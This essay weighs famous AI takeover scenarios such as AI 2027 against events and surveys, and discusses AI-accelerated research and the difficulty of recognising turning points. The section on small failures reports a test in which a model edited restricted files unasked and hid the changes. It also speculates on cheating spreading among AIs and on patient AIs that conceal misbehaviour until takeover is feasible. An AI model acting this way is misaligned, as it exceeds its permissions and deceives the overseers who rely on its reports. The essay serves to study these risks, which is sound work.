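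Neither survey can show whether experts expect decisive acts as often as famous scenarios depict them. To find out, researchers would have to ask something like, "If humans lose control of AI, what is the chance that most of the loss happens within one month?" Suppose experts answered 30 per cent on average, while eight of the ten best-known scenarios showed humans losing control in less than a month. The famous scenarios would then over-represent sudden takeovers, but readers might be responsible, since they made those scenarios famous. The figures wouldn't be evidence against any one of the eight.

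### How the predictions in *AI 2027* have fared

Events are a better test than surveys for scenarios that give dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened, and finds that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, something expected after ten months would take about fifteen. The group averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead would give 75 per cent.

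By the middle of 2026 the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even the lower figure implies a smaller forecasting error than it seems to, because *AI 2027* depicts human-level AI arriving in the year its writers thought most likely, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

Outsiders have also been fairly complimentary. *Checking in on AI-2027* finds that a prediction about how well AI agents would use a computer was about a month early. FutureSearch's forecasters had thought the scenario far-fetched, but a year later, in *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they saw many parallels in how AI companies and the American government were behaving. They also moved their own forecast for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031. But they admit that they can't measure how many of a story's details came true. Readers looking for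 parallels will find them more easily than misses, because events that didn't happen don't make the news.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December 2026, Cleo Nardo judges the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* to be roughly on track, but notes that the scenario also had China centralising its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, whereas several Chinese companies still compete independently. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario similarly did well on chatbots and AI assistants, but badly on propaganda and on the internet splitting into ideological camps.

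The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with events.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on a test of programming by mid-2025 | Trend | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Trend | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Trend | It reached that value by October |
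| Leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Premise of the takeover | 0–2 months among American companies |
| China centralises its AI work by mid-2026 | Political turning point | It had not done so by December 2026 |
| Committee votes on a suspect AI in October 2027 | Branch point | Not yet due |
| Humans lose control around December 2027 | Point of no return | Not yet due |

Only one turning point on this list is already due, and it didn't happen. That is weak evidence about the others, particularly because it concerned a government's decision rather than an AI's. Another famous forecast also can't be fully judged yet. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

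Correct predictions of trends don't make up for the missing evidence about turning points. The hopeful and catastrophic endings of *AI 2027* share the same text until the vote in October 2027, so nothing that happens before then can be evidence for one over the other. Fast progress isn't evidence for sudden scenarios over gradual ones either. Suppose someone gives a sudden takeover a probability of 10 per cent, a gradual loss of control 10 per cent, and neither 80 per cent, and thinks fast progress is twice as likely in each of the first two futures as in the third. After seeing fast progress, that person should raise the first two probabilities to about 17 per cent each. Loss of control has become more likely overall, but the sudden and gradual versions are still equally likely.

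A scenario's premises are more informative than its turning point, because they can prove false long before the turning point is due. *AI 2027* depends on one company being well ahead, so that its AI can become dominant before another does. With rivals no more than two months behind, the leading AI would have less time without competitors, and its makers would be under more pressure to hurry. Having less time makes a takeover by a single AI less likely, but the pressure to hurry makes it more likely that a dangerous AI goes unnoticed.

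### Faster research and a threshold without a date

Another premise of *AI 2027*, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, has held up better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

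Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica points out that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

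Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up research progress by a factor of 1.7. This puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group had found the scenario too fast on most other measures. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model. The group now expects AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

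Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores predictions against 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, underestimated it most. Rapid AI improvement is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a scenario as mere storytelling. But these results are about the speed of progress, and progress can be fast without a decisive moment.

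Anthropic's own records show how hard it can be to date a threshold. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

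On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Its safety policy allows either basis.

A historian could therefore date the crossing to July, when it may have happened, or to November, when the company announced it. There may have been no abrupt change on either date. This fits Timothy B. Lee's prediction that there would be no clear day on which AI took over AI research, although Lee expected much steadier progress. Anthropic's threshold is still useful because a company needs some point at which it has to act. Acting on an expectation also makes sense if the point of no return might come before anyone can measure it, but outsiders can't check an expectation as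 easily as a test score.

### What small failures can and can't show

Companies have already caught AI systems acting against the people they work for, at least in tests. FutureSearch describes a 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit restricted files and then hid the changes, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic's testers called this reckless. In another test the model broke out of a restricted environment, but the researchers had told it to try.

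Hiding a few edits is closer to the small defections in a gradual scenario than to a decisive betrayal. Many such failures adding up would fit Boaz Barak's guess that a bad outcome would have no single cause. But the public hears only about failures that a company noticed and chose to publish, so behaviour that a model hid well would go unreported.

Hundreds of separate AIs might all misbehave at once without a shared plan if they copied one another. This would weaken the objection that sudden scenarios require AIs to coordinate first. Suppose each act of cheating leads, on average, to 0.5 further acts. One act then leads to an average total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and above 1 the cheating can spread through most of a large network. A slight increase in how readily AIs copy one another could therefore turn a few isolated cases into a widespread failure, creating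 a turning point without a leader or a plan. But copying an attempt to seize power would be far riskier for an AI than copying a way to cheat on a task, so such attempts might spread much less easily.

Failures like these can't show what AI systems would do if they could take over. In the threshold model, an AI that would take over if it could doesn't try when its chance of success is 1 per cent, and neither does an AI that would never want to. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two even with years of records from systems too weak to succeed.

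Small misbehaviour is only slightly more revealing. Bostrom's patient AI would avoid it, so a model that hides its misbehaviour clumsily enough to get caught probably isn't following a careful long-term plan, though its successor might be. Anthropic's test shows that people sometimes get warnings. Whether those warnings help depends on whether companies fix the underlying cause or only the behaviour they caught.

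### Recognising a turning point at the time

If AI development did pass a turning point, people might not recognise it until later, and they might then exaggerate how obvious it had been. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who weren't told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent. Readers who were told that the British had won said the evidence had made that result about 57 per cent likely. When Fischhoff told people that the Gurkhas had won, the probability they gave to a Gurkha victory also rose.

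Anyone who writes a scenario backwards from its ending already knows the result, so the warning signs will seem clearer to the writer than they would to the characters. The writer may then conclude that the characters were foolish or that the outcome was inevitable. Readers of the news in 2028 could make the same mistake about 2026. The hidden edits in Anthropic's test would look like the first stage of a takeover if one had happened by then, and like an ordinary software fault if nothing had.

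People also have trouble recognizing which events of their own time later generations will consider important. Joseph Risi, Amit Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Predicting History* (2019), using nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. They used markings such as secrecy and urgency to estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, then compared these estimates with historians' later choices of cables for the government's official record of its foreign policy. The estimates predicted those choices poorly. Computer models that also used the cables' text did better, but they still flagged many cables that historians left out and missed many that they chose.

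Turning points are hard to recognise partly because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 notable things happen in AI in a year, and historians will eventually call one of them a turning point. If an observer has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it and wrongly picks out only 2 per cent of the rest, they will announce about 21 turning points, and only about one announcement in 26 will be right. People who follow AI closely and hear of a historic breakthrough every few weeks are in roughly this position.

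The philosopher Arthur Danto explained why some descriptions of events can only be given afterwards. Nobody in 1618 could have reported that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long it would last. The narrator of *AI 2027* describes December 2027 with this kind of hindsight, as the month when humans lose their last realistic chance and hardly anyone notices. The committee's vote two months earlier is less typical of history, because everyone in the room knows it matters. On this evidence, a point of no return is more realistic when the characters don't notice it. But a writer can also use their failure to notice to avoid explaining what happened.

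Observers can guard against hindsight by writing down their judgements early. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* states what evidence would change each of its verdicts. Someone could do the same for turning points by listing the ten most important AI events of 2026 now, with the probability that each will still seem decisive in 2036. If the list gave Anthropic's announcement a 5 per cent chance and historians later treated it as the turning point, the list would show how little the announcement had revealed about its importance at the time.
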